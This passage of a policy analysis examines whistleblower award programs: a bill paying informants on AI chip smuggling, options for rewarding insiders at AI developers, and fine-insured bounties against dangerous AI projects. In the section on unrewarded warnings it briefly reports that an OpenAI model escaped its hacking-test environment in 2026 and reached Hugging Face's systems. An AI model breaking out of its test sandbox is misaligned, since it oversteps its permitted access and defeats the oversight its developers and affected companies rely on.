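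The Senate bill, however, has no $1 million minimum. If BIS collected $400,000 from a small freight company, the informant could receive $40,000 to $120,000 under the Senate bill but would receive nothing under the House version. Small companies handle much of this trade, so the difference could matter a lot. Having no minimum could also bring in many minor reports, and BIS would have to open a formal investigation into every credible one within 60 days.

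Commerce could ban people from filing more reports if they had repeatedly filed ones that weren't credible. The SEC's ban covers only award claims. The bill also lets people report anonymously without a lawyer, and Commerce's ban would be hard to enforce against them.

### Gaps in the copy

Some of the SEC's rules fit export controls badly. A compliance officer at a server manufacturer may be the first to notice that a customer's paperwork makes no sense. Under the Act, as at the SEC, she normally couldn't claim an award for what she learned on the job until 120 days after telling her superiors. She could report sooner if she reasonably believed it necessary to prevent "significant financial harm". Fraud usually causes such harm, but selling chips illegally makes the company money until it is caught. She could argue that the eventual fine would be harmful enough, but a cautious officer might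 wait, and in 120 days the servers could be in China.

The same exceptions apply to people who got their information by committing a crime. Someone who stole a supervisor's emails could apparently become eligible for an award by describing the contents to that supervisor and waiting 120 days. IAPS suggests limiting the exceptions to compliance staff and others whose jobs would disqualify them.

Unlike the SEC's rules, neither version clearly deals with an informant who helped to plan the violation. IAPS thinks people are very unlikely to stage violations for the money, because awards come out of fines on the wrongdoer. That reasoning holds for a smuggler who owns his company, but a salesman could arrange an illegal sale, report his employer and collect a share of the employer's fine. Under the Senate's bill, Commerce could refuse to pay him, whereas the House version would require it to pay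 at least 10 percent unless it could show that he had obtained his information through a crime. An exclusion like the one in the car safety law would make him ineligible.

The Senate's bill also repeats the wording that caused trouble in *Digital Realty*. It forbids employers to punish a whistleblower for complaining internally, but defines a whistleblower as somebody who has given information to Commerce. A court that followed the Supreme Court's reasoning would probably not protect an employee whose boss fired her before she contacted the government. Kean's version avoids this by explicitly protecting people who have complained only to their employer. People who qualify under either version would have much the same remedies as under Dodd-Frank. These may be of little use to an employee in Singapore or Malaysia, whose employer might ignore an American court.

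### Two fines of $100 million

Suppose an engineer at a US server manufacturer reports that her employer knowingly sold restricted servers to a front for a Chinese company. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, so illegal sales of $50 million could lead to a fine of $100 million. If BIS collects all of it, the engineer's award would be $10 million to $30 million. With a 10 percent chance that BIS collects the fine and a 20 percent share for the engineer, her expected award is $2 million. That should tempt even a well-paid engineer, although a fine this large would be unusual.

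Suppose that BIS imposes the same fine on a reseller in Malaysia that consists of a rented office and a bank account. The owners close the company, BIS collects nothing, and the bookkeeper who reported it receives nothing. If BIS seized $500,000 that the reseller kept in an American bank, the bookkeeper would get $50,000 to $150,000, or at most 0.15 percent of the fine. A young company can handle huge orders with very little money of its own. Even if BIS had collected all the cash that Megaspeed held at the end of 2023, a 30 percent award would have come to only $1.7 million.

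The bookkeeper probably knows more about the smuggling than the engineer does. She sees who pays for the servers and where the trucks take them, while the manufacturer may see only a plausible customer in Kuala Lumpur. Her best chance of an award is evidence against a company that can pay, such as an email showing that the American seller knew where the servers were going.

IAPS acknowledges this weakness but thinks the program would still work, because the large server builders and distributors are mostly American and many foreign companies have assets or business in the United States. This is a good argument for established companies but much less convincing for resellers that exist only to buy chips.

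BIS can also hurt a foreign reseller by banning it from buying American goods, but a ban raises no money, so the informant would earn nothing. A worse problem is that the award clauses in both versions of the bill pay only a percentage of fines, even though both describe the program as rewarding information that leads to fines or forfeited property. If the bookkeeper's tip led the government to seize $100 million worth of servers and it never collected a fine, she would apparently get nothing. Letting Commerce pay informants 10 to 30 percent of what seized goods sell for would help people like her more than raising the share of fines it pays.

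### What happened in Singapore

In March 2025 Singaporean authorities acted on an anonymous tip and arrested three people accused of smuggling $390 million worth of AI servers. IAPS cites the case as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward.

The tip is reasonable evidence that people outside the United States notice smuggling and will report it. It is weaker evidence for paying them, because the informant came forward when no American reward program existed. Because the tip was anonymous, outsiders also can't tell whether it came from an employee, a competitor or an unpaid supplier.

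The case also shows why it is difficult to pay informants abroad. In theory, BIS could impose a fine of up to $780 million for illegal exports worth $390 million, and an informant's share could reach $234 million. But if Singapore prosecuted the case and BIS collected no fine of its own, the informant would have no claim under the bill, even if she had sent BIS the same tip.

### When the deal was legal

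An award also requires a violation, and until recently some of the trade that worried U.S. policymakers was legal. A Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could rent access to them in another country. McGuire also describes a loophole that lets American companies sell AI chips without a license to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States. An employee who reported such a deal would not have qualified for an award, even if she was sure it helped China.

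A rule of November 16, 2026 makes some violations much easier to recognize. It requires a license for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and bars China from renting large quantities of chips that it can't buy. Before the rule, a warehouse worker in California had to know who really controlled a Singaporean customer. Now she may only need to know that the exporter shipped the chips without a license. She is also more likely to be reporting an American exporter, which BIS can fine.

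### The Treasury already pays for some of this

Some people who report chip smuggling can already claim an award from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering. Congress created FinCEN's whistleblower program in 2020 and expanded it to cover sanctions violations in 2022. The awards are also 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, in cases worth over $1 million. BIS has encouraged people with information about illegal exports to report to FinCEN, because smugglers often launder money or deal with companies under sanctions.

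But FinCEN can pay only after the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a civil fine from BIS alone doesn't qualify. Suppose a manufacturer ships servers to Malaysia without a license, and an ordinary company pays for them openly through its own bank. BIS could fine the manufacturer, but there may be no money laundering or sanctions violation, so the employee who reported it would get nothing from FinCEN. The new program would pay in cases like this.

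An informant whose case falls under both programs would be safer reporting to both on the same day. Under the Senate's bill, information isn't original if Commerce already has it "from any other source". If she went to FinCEN first and it passed her tip to BIS, she could lose her claim at Commerce because of her own report. The House version prevents this by making an exception for the person who was the original source.

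The Senate's bill would give Commerce 120 days to start its program, and the House version would give it 180. A working program will probably take longer, because neither bill penalizes Commerce for missing the deadline and other agencies have taken years to set up similar programs. The Treasury proposed detailed rules for FinCEN's program only in March 2026, more than five years after Congress created it, and the car safety regulator took nine years.

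### Where the money would go

Supporters argue that the program would cost taxpayers little or nothing. When a whistleblower's information led to a fine, the full amount Commerce collected would normally go into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. Awards can't exceed 30 percent of the fine, so a $100 million fine would leave at least $70 million. That money could pay for running the program and investigating reports and, once all outstanding awards had been paid, for enforcing export controls generally. The Senate bill would return anything left at the end of the year to the Treasury, except money set aside for awards, while the House version would keep at least $100 million in the fund.

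IAPS calculates that the penalty in a single large smuggling case could exceed BIS's 2025 budget, but it also reports that export penalties, including criminal ones, have totaled only $29 million in the median year since 2011. If tips from eligible informants had led to all of those penalties, awards in that year would have totaled $2.9 million to $8.7 million. The SEC awarded $60 million in 2025, a low year for its program. The new program could still easily cover its own costs, since one large case would pay for years of staff. But it would be far smaller than the SEC's unless BIS started winning much bigger fines. It would help to raise the maximum civil penalty, as a separate bill would do, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 for that bill.

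IAPS worries that letting BIS spend leftover money on general enforcement would give the agency a reason to pursue unfair penalties, so it recommends limiting the fund to awards and the program's own costs. The Senate's bill may create a more immediate problem, because BIS can spend on itself any money that Commerce decides not to pay an informant. After a $100 million fine, denying a 30 percent award would leave BIS with an extra $30 million, about 16 percent of its 2025 budget. Either IAPS's limit or the House's requirement to pay awards would greatly reduce this conflict of interest.

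IAPS would also let fines from criminal prosecutions go into the fund. The Senate bill changes the law on where criminal fines go, but it still describes deposits as fines that Commerce collects in its own cases. This matters because the Justice Department handles the most serious smuggling. Unlike the Senate bill, the House version lets Commerce choose to give awards from related cases that other agencies bring.

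### Better tips for a small agency

BIS already has too few investigators, so it may struggle to handle more tips. IAPS replies that insiders would supply better leads, with documents and explanations that save investigators time, and that BIS was due to receive 23 percent more money in fiscal year 2026. Call and colleagues' work on financial fraud supports the claim that employees' information strengthens cases. Still, Casey and Niblett's warning about agencies that can't tell good tips from bad ones seems more relevant to BIS than to the SEC, which has a large office for sorting tips.

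Companies can also argue that they already have hotlines. The Semiconductor Industry Association says its members offer employees anonymous ways to report illegal diversion, though it hasn't identified which members do. But a hotline can't help much when the people running the company are the smugglers, as they presumably are at a shell company.

The best argument for the bill is that even a modest improvement in detection could be valuable. Huawei could have made more than a million AI processors from the silicon it got through TSMC. IAPS estimates that a possible $1 billion fine on TSMC could have produced a $300 million award for whoever exposed the violation. If an award on that scale had led somebody to report the front companies a few months earlier, it would probably have been worth the money. However, the evidence that awards deter violations comes from accounting and health care,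 and a smuggler whom the US can't reach has less to fear than a listed company does.

### Progress in Congress

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the bill in April 2025, and Kean and Representative Julie Johnson introduced a House version that December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 43 to 1 on April 22, 2026, four weeks before the Senate passed its version.

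In June Kean filed an amendment to add the House version to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Filing doesn't guarantee adoption, and the signs since then have not been encouraging. McGuire wrote on December 5 that Congress would probably pass three export control measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) identifies the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to be trackable, as one of three bills that the Senate might add to its defense bill. If both sources mean the same three bills, the whistleblower bill is not among them.

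The House could still pass the Senate's text unchanged and send it to the president. That would be the quickest route, but Commerce would be free to refuse awards, and employees would not get the House's stronger protections. If the two chambers don't agree on a text before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

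## Proposals to reward insiders at AI companies

An employee who reports smuggled chips can point to a broken export rule, but an engineer who thinks her employer is about to release a dangerous AI model often can't, because few laws set a standard for how safe a model must be. The existing award programs can pay her only if the company has also done something they cover, such as lying to investors or defrauding the government.

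### What existing programs already cover

AI employees can use the SEC program when their employer breaks securities law, for example in how it markets its technology or raises money, as Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Private companies also may not deceive investors, but listed companies must publish much more, which gives them more chances to say something false. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026.

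Suppose a listed AI developer tells shareholders that it never releases a model that has failed a certain safety test, and an engineer knows that managers have just released one. If the SEC acted on her tip and collected $50 million, she would receive $5 million to $15 million. The SEC would first have to show that the test mattered to a reasonable investor, which is harder than showing that invented sales did. The award would be for exposing the lie, so if the company had told shareholders that the model failed, the engineer would have no claim, however dangerous the model was.

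In February 2025 the SEC set up a unit to pursue fraud involving new technologies, including AI. But by March 2026 its current leadership had brought only one AI-related fraud case, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise.

The False Claims Act covers developers that sell to the federal government. If a company charged an agency $20 million for a model and falsely certified that it had run the security tests in the contract, an employee could bring a qui tam suit. If the government joined the suit, the employee would get 15 to 25 percent of the recovery. Triple damages would come to $60 million if the untested model were worthless to the agency, and the employee's share would be $9 million to $15 million. If skipping the tests cost the agency only $1 million, the share would be at most $750,000. The falsehood must also have mattered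 to the government's decision to pay, and Brook Jackson's case over the Pfizer vaccine trial shows that a suit can fail when the government stands by what it bought.

The Justice Department has run a pilot program since 2024 that pays informants part of the money criminals forfeit. Debevoise notes that it excludes anyone who took part in the crime. It also doesn't help an insider whose employer has committed no crime.

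### The complaint about OpenAI's contracts

In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was making departing employees choose between losing their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned) and signing a broad agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI.

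Lawyers for some of the OpenAI employees also wrote to the SEC's then-chairman, Gary Gensler. Senator Grassley's office obtained the letter. According to Luskin, its main allegations were that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and required employees to get the company's approval before telling federal authorities anything and to give up any whistleblower award. Terms like these could violate Rule 21F-17, which bans obstructing reports to the SEC.

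OpenAI says it has corrected its agreements. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any penalty, and it has brought fewer cases of this kind since. If it had fined OpenAI $18 million, as it did J.P. Morgan Securities, the employees who blew the whistle could have shared $1.8 million to $5.4 million for exposing a contract. They went to the SEC because it had a rule about contracts, whereas no agency had a rule about most of the dangers they wanted to discuss.

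The complaint may still have done some good if it helped change the agreements. Contracts that no court would enforce can still keep employees quiet, because the employees don't know they are unenforceable. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found this effect in a March 2026 report cited by Sayidali and colleagues.

### No violation, no fine, no award

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives an example of a dangerous release that may break no law. A company's own tests show that a model can easily be tricked into giving very effective help to somebody making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report violations, so it might not protect a tester who told the government. If there was no violation, an award program would also pay her nothing, because awards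 are a share of the fine.

In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from the environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who had seen the risk and warned the government beforehand. The law might not have protected her. She also could not have earned a percentage of a fine, because nothing had happened yet, and there would still have been no fine if officials had acted on her warning and prevented the break-in. The car safety program has this problem too, but carmakers at least have a legal duty to report defects.

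New laws are beginning to create similar duties for AI developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report serious incidents, and not to mislead the public about catastrophic risks. An employee who sees managers ignoring the framework now has a legal violation to report. But the fines are small, because amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

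None of the laws in the table pays awards. The last column shows what a share of the maximum fine would be worth if they did.

| Law | Maximum fine | 10–30% award |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000–$300,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000–$300,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $300,000–$900,000 |
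| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $15 million–$45 million if revenue is $5 billion |

If California or New York copied the SEC's rules exactly, an informant would receive nothing for a first violation, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million. Prosecutors would have to prove at least two violations in the same case before the informant could be paid. A state could drop the minimum, as the Senate did in its chip smuggling bill, but an informant could still receive at most $300,000 for one California violation.

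The European fines are large enough to support substantial awards. The EU AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, has a reporting channel for insiders but offers them no money.

### A bill that protects but doesn't pay

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) could protect employees and contractors who report a danger even if the company has broken no other law. Senator Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025 with senators from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a House version. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that could let outsiders steal a company's technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

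Under the bill, an employee could report to her managers, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress. If her employer punished her, she could complain to the Labor Department and later sue in federal court for her job back, twice her lost pay and other damages. No contract could take these rights away. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, think these protections would fill the most important gap in existing law. They add that the bill probably wouldn't protect reports of highly speculative harms, or leaks to the media and watchdog groups.

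The bill offers no award. Luskin explains that Congress usually offers awards only when it also sets standards for an industry, which it hasn't done for AI. The sponsors were also trying to solve a different problem. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) stresses how restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements affect people who want to talk to the government. Grassley presumably doesn't object to awards in principle, since he led the 1986 reform that raised them under the False Claims Act.

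There is also a political reason for leaving an award out of the bill. Bullock and Arnold point out that the bill only requires companies not to retaliate, and that it had met no substantial resistance from the industry when they wrote. An award would need either taxpayer money or new fines, and fines would need rules defining a violation. That would have drawn a bill with little opposition into a fight over AI regulation.

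The case for leaving out awards is therefore mostly that a bill without them is more likely to pass. That is a fair argument, but Callahan and Dworkin studied state whistleblower laws and found that protection alone has a poor record.

Supporters have also found weaknesses in the protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete the phrase about failing to respond appropriately. That phrase would make an employee prove both that the danger was real and that her employer's response was inadequate, and the employer could cite almost any response in its defense. They also want the act to cover researchers at outside organizations that test models before release, who may see that a developer has hidden bad results but don't work for the developer.

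*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) proposes fining companies that retaliate up to 1 percent of their worldwide revenue, or up to $50 million for a developer with $5 billion in revenue. Under the proposal, the fine would ideally go to the harmed employee. This would be a very large award, but she would receive it for suffering retaliation rather than for providing useful information. An employee whose warning persuaded her managers to fix the problem would get nothing, while one fired for a less important warning might get $50 million.

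### The bill's progress and its rivals

The Senate referred the bill to its health and labor committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and *S. 1792*, a page on the tracking site LegisLetter, lists no action since. Yet 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to back the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of getting a vote.

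More ambitious bills have followed. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which included whistleblower protection and rules for the most advanced models. It would also have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On July 23, they and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

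By early December there were three serious bills to regulate advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026): Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet federal safety standards, though most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months.

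These bills matter for awards because they would create duties that a company could break. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act will include civil penalties for violations. If Congress set those penalties high enough, it could add an SEC-style award in a few pages. On Luskin's account of how Congress usually works, this would be the natural time to add one. But this Congress has only weeks left, so supporters will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

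### What thirty earlier whistleblowers suggest

Little research deals specifically with awards for AI insiders. Beri and Baker, who studied 30 cases, know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, by Wu (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own.

Nearly all of the whistleblowers studied had a moral motive, and about a quarter had a financial one. Five hoped for money from outside their organization, such as a share of a recovery, and five hoped to gain something from the organization itself. Money could have been the sole motive only for Harry Markopolos.

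Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organization, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. In at least two-thirds of the cases, the whistleblower first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick compared with the median duration of the frauds in this sample, about three years, but an AI developer may release several new models in a year. An AI program would have to get people to report sooner than they have in the past, and it would have to act on their reports sooner.

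Beri and Baker propose awards of 10 to 30 percent of the fine, like the SEC's, or a larger share if the fine is too small for that to make up for losing a lucrative career. The fine should exceed what a company expects to gain by breaking the law. An award should always be smaller than the fine, because otherwise an employee and her employer could agree to break the law, collect the award and split the profit.

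Most of their other recommendations concern people who are afraid or unsure:

- The law should ban retaliation, and the government should offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
- Insiders should be able to report anonymously, to an office that protects their identities against hackers.
- The office should have enough staff to deal with tips properly, and it should advertise itself through press releases and compulsory training.
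- A separate advice service should help people decide whether they have good reason to suspect a violation.

They also suggest special visas for informants abroad. They warn that introducing very high fines and awards all at once might make companies resist other rules, such as audits, so it may be better for lawmakers to expand a program gradually.

The advice service seems especially useful because AI rules can depend on judgments about a system that nobody has used yet. But Beri and Baker's awards depend on a fine, so they would not reward somebody who reports a danger that breaks no law.

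Beri and Baker answer doubts about their sample of famous successes by noting that some of their findings match other research. Relators in the drug industry, for instance, gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though they could win large awards. But those relators had all sued, so neither sample includes anyone who kept quiet. People who report may differ from everyone else in having a strong moral motive. If so, money might matter most to the people missing from both samples.

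The cases also end in 2020, and 43 percent took place in government. An AI engineer may have much more to lose than a civil servant, who risks her salary and perhaps her pension.

### Comparing an award with lost shares

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. An engineer at that median would accumulate roughly $245,000 to $317,000 in shares each year. The largest award in the California row of the table, $300,000, would replace a little over six months' pay. With a 10 percent chance of success, its expected value would be $30,000.

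Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million. If an insider expects to lose that much and has a 10 percent chance of winning 30 percent of a fine, the fine would have to be about $67 million for her to break even on average. That is 67 times California's maximum for one violation, but less than half the maximum EU fine for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Reporting anonymously might let her keep her job. If it reduced her chance of losing the $2 million to one in four, a fine of about $17 million would be enough.

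At a private company, employees often depend on the company to organize sales of their shares. Once it is listed, they can usually sell vested shares on the market after an initial waiting period, which weakens the employer's hold over them. But unvested shares remain at risk, and a report could also lower the share price. If an engineer has $3 million in shares and her report causes a 10 percent fall, she loses $300,000 even if she stays anonymous. Selling before she reports could be insider trading.

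The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give a whistleblower who wins a retaliation case twice her lost pay, but Gitau and colleagues say it is unsettled whether that includes shares that haven't vested. They want the bill to say that it does. They also suggest letting a whistleblower's shares vest early, which they compare to an SEC award because it would give her a strong incentive to report.

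Many people at AI companies are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these employees stay and work for up to two years, with extensions while their complaint is pending. For some, this would probably be worth more than an award they might receive years later.

The risk to jobs came to look more real in the fall of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers dispute this. Koch (2026) writes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, that one of the researchers had been a contact for an outside group investigating the Hugging Face incident. Koch runs an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, so he isn't neutral,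 and outsiders can't tell who is right. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not have helped the researchers in any case, because it protects reports to managers and the government, and they were accused of sharing information with outside groups.

### Paying when there is no fine

A government could use its own budget or a fee on developers to pay insiders who warn of dangers that break no law. Ten awards of $2 million each would cost $20 million a year. This is a third of what the SEC awarded in 2025, a low year, and 0.4 percent of the revenue of a company with $5 billion in annual sales. The awards would be fairly easy to fund, but deciding who has earned them would be harder.

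The simplest version is a fixed payment, perhaps $500,000 for any report that an agency confirms reveals a serious danger. Insiders would know the amount in advance, which SEC whistleblowers usually don't. But any single figure is too small for some people and larger than necessary for others. A $500,000 payment might persuade a contractor who has $50,000 to lose, but it would do little to persuade a senior researcher with $5 million in unvested shares.

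Income replacement would vary with each person's pay. A fund could pay whistleblowers who lost their jobs their old salary and equity for up to three years, or about $1.7 million for the median Anthropic engineer. In the insider's bet, this reduces what she could lose by reporting instead of adding a prize. If the fund covered nearly all of her losses, even a modest moral motive would be enough for her to report, and Beri and Baker's cases suggest that such motives are common among whistleblowers. The fund would also pay nothing when an employer treated a whistleblower well.

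The fund would have to determine whether somebody lost her job because of her report. It could use a rule that California already has, which presumes that a punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. But an employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work might then file a weak report to qualify. The fund could limit this by paying only if the agency found the report useful, though that would bring back some of the uncertainty that income replacement is meant to remove.

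Legal help costs less than an award and arrives earlier. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, offers defense grants and puts insiders in touch with lawyers, some of whom work for free. It also lets insiders consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. An insider who is only unsure of her rights may need nothing more, but legal help won't make up for losing $2 million in shares. In their best-practice guide, Ganz and Koch call for compensation, protection of equity and visas, and expert staff at the agencies that receive reports. They don't recommend awards. The British whistleblowers who spoke to the financial regulators had similar priorities.

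A prize could reward the most valuable warnings after the event. A panel of experts might meet once a year, review what each informant revealed and what happened next, and pay several million dollars for the best reports. Unlike a share of a fine, a prize could go to somebody whose warning prevented any harm from happening. But an insider would have to risk her career on the judgment of a panel that might not yet exist. British tax informants face a similar uncertainty, although they at least know how much tax the authority collected.

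Income replacement combined with early legal help seems the best of these options to start with. It addresses the losses AI employees face and gives them less reason to invent a danger. Prizes for exceptional cases could follow once a panel has some experience judging reports.

### Trade secrets

Paying for information might encourage employees to take more than they need. LawAI warns that if a whistleblower law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could steal a competitor's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments copy it.

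To avoid rewarding leaks or theft, a program could pay only for confidential reports to the government. An employee can describe a failed safety test, name the managers who saw the result and say where the records are without copying the model. The program could refuse to pay anyone who took material that the report didn't require. Somebody willing to sell a model illegally could probably get far more from a competitor or a foreign government than from any award, so a well-designed program shouldn't make theft much more tempting. However, it would create a new store of sensitive reports that the agency would have to protect from hackers.

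Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity may not cover an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law, so a program that invited such reports would need to extend it. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity for protected disclosures generally.

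A private prize would be riskier still. Members of a charity's panel aren't government officials, so an insider who sent them confidential test results could be sued or even prosecuted. A private funder could avoid this risk by judging only information that was already public, or by asking an agency to confirm that a report had been useful without revealing its contents.

### Exaggerated dangers

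People who want an award for reporting fraud have to show that it happened. A report that an AI model is dangerous is partly a forecast, so the informant has more room to exaggerate. An engineer who thinks a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster may be tempted to write 20 percent if a higher number brings a larger payment. She may even come to believe the higher number, since experts disagree widely about such risks.

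The program can reduce the temptation by paying for facts instead of forecasts. Investigators can check whether a model failed a test, whether managers knew and whether the company told the regulator something else. An agency with its own experts could run the test again. It could also refuse to pay anyone who knowingly lied, as the SEC does. These rules would exclude some sincere people whose fears rest on general arguments about AI, but they can usually make those arguments in public without revealing secrets.

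Safety researchers need separate award rules, because finding dangers is their job. A tester may discover dozens of flaws a year, most of which the company fixes. Paying her for each one would make little sense, and she might start hiding flaws from her managers so she could report them to the government first. The SEC's 120-day wait for compliance staff would be too long for her, because a company could finish and release a model in that time.

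A better rule might be to pay only when the company has hidden or ignored a serious finding. Gitau and colleagues want to remove a similar condition, about failing to respond appropriately, from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. They are probably right about protection, because an employee has to be able to count on it before she speaks. An award is different because the agency decides on it after it has had time to find out what the company did with the warning.

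## Fine-insured bounties for dangerous AI development

A fine-insured bounty would give an informant the whole fine instead of a percentage, and an insurer would pay it if the violator couldn't. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, devised the scheme to enforce nearly all criminal law. He described it in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a January 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and named it the following year in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*. His main target was the "blue wall of silence", police officers' habit of covering for one another. If anyone could earn a large sum by exposing a crime, including one by an officer, police would have a financial reason to report one another.

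Parts of the idea are older. Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* notes that Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 to pay law enforcers out of the fines they collect, and that Steven Shavell discussed compulsory insurance in 1986 as a way to deal with offenders too poor to pay. It also lists a 2022 blog post by Andrew Quinn, *AI Bounties Revisited*. In April 2023 *Fine-Insured Bounties as AI Deterrent*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, imagined Arkansas imposing a $1,000 fine on anyone who tried to advance AI and giving the money to whoever turned them in. The post calls itself a "hare-brained scheme". Extinction Bounties, an unsigned website, has since developed the idea in much more detail. No government appears to have adopted it, and Extinction Bounties' *Next Steps* recommends small pilots in other fields before trying it on AI.

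Commercial bail in the United States resembles fine-insured bounties. A bail company promises to pay the court if a defendant misses trial, and a bounty hunter may pursue a defendant who flees. In *Expand Bounty Hunting*, Hanson quotes a newspaper report that these companies' clients are more likely to appear in court, and more likely to be caught if they flee, perhaps because the companies choose their clients carefully. This is decent evidence that private incentives can work. But bounty hunters in AI cases would have to prove that a project broke the law, not just catch a named fugitive.

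### From a banned act to a premium

In its simplest form, the scheme works like this:

1. A law defines the banned act and fixes the fine.
2. Anyone may collect evidence and try to prove a violation in court.
3. The first person to succeed receives the fine.
4. Everyone who could commit the violation must carry insurance that pays the fine.
5. The insurer sets the premium according to the risk, and can demand inspections or limits on what the client does.

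Hanson's version differs in one important way, because he would set the fine and the bounty separately and usually make the bounty smaller.

Suppose the fine is $10 million and an insurer estimates a 5 percent chance that a court will convict a certain developer this year. The insurer's expected loss is 0.05 × $10 million, so it has to charge about $500,000 plus its own costs and profit. It can also make money by reducing the risk. If a $100,000 inspection leads to changes that cut the chance of conviction to 2 percent, the expected loss falls by $300,000.

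Suppose the inspector then finds a hidden training run that probably breaks the law, and the insurer raises its estimate to 60 percent. When the policy comes up for renewal, the insurer would have to charge at least $6 million or refuse cover. Under the rules Hanson proposes in *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, it can't drop the developer before then, so it would press the developer to stop. If it refused cover, then according to Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?*, bounty hunters would treat the refusal as a clue and investigate.

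Once a violation has happened, the insurer has good reason to withhold the evidence, because a conviction would cost it $10 million. A commenter on Hanson's *Who Vouches For You?* argues that insurers would avoid even collecting information that a bounty hunter might later obtain. Hanson would impose higher fines on clients who choose more privacy, and use betting markets to set the increase. That would be difficult with only a handful of leading AI developers.

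A short story in Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* illustrates the problem, apparently unintentionally. An insurer wants a quarter of a scientist's pay to cover her new job, because a tipster has sold it evidence that her employer is cutting corners on safety. Nobody can get affordable cover, so nobody takes the jobs, and the company soon goes bankrupt. The insurer has stopped the project without ever reporting the evidence. According to rumor, its staff then sold the evidence back to the founder at a large profit.

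Extinction Bounties also points to aviation, where insurers refused to cover airlines that didn't meet strict safety standards. But those insurers could learn from a long record of crashes. An AI insurer would start with no convictions to study, so its 5 percent would be little more than a guess.

### When a colleague can earn the fine

If 20 people know about the hidden run and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent. If half of such reports led to a conviction, the premium would have to be about $4.4 million.

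Paying a whistleblower the whole fine is a much stronger incentive than paying a share of it. If the fine is $10 million, a researcher who expects to lose $2 million by reporting needs a 20 percent chance of winning the award to break even, compared with 67 percent if the award is only 30 percent of the fine.

| | SEC-style award | Fine-insured bounty |
|---|---|---|
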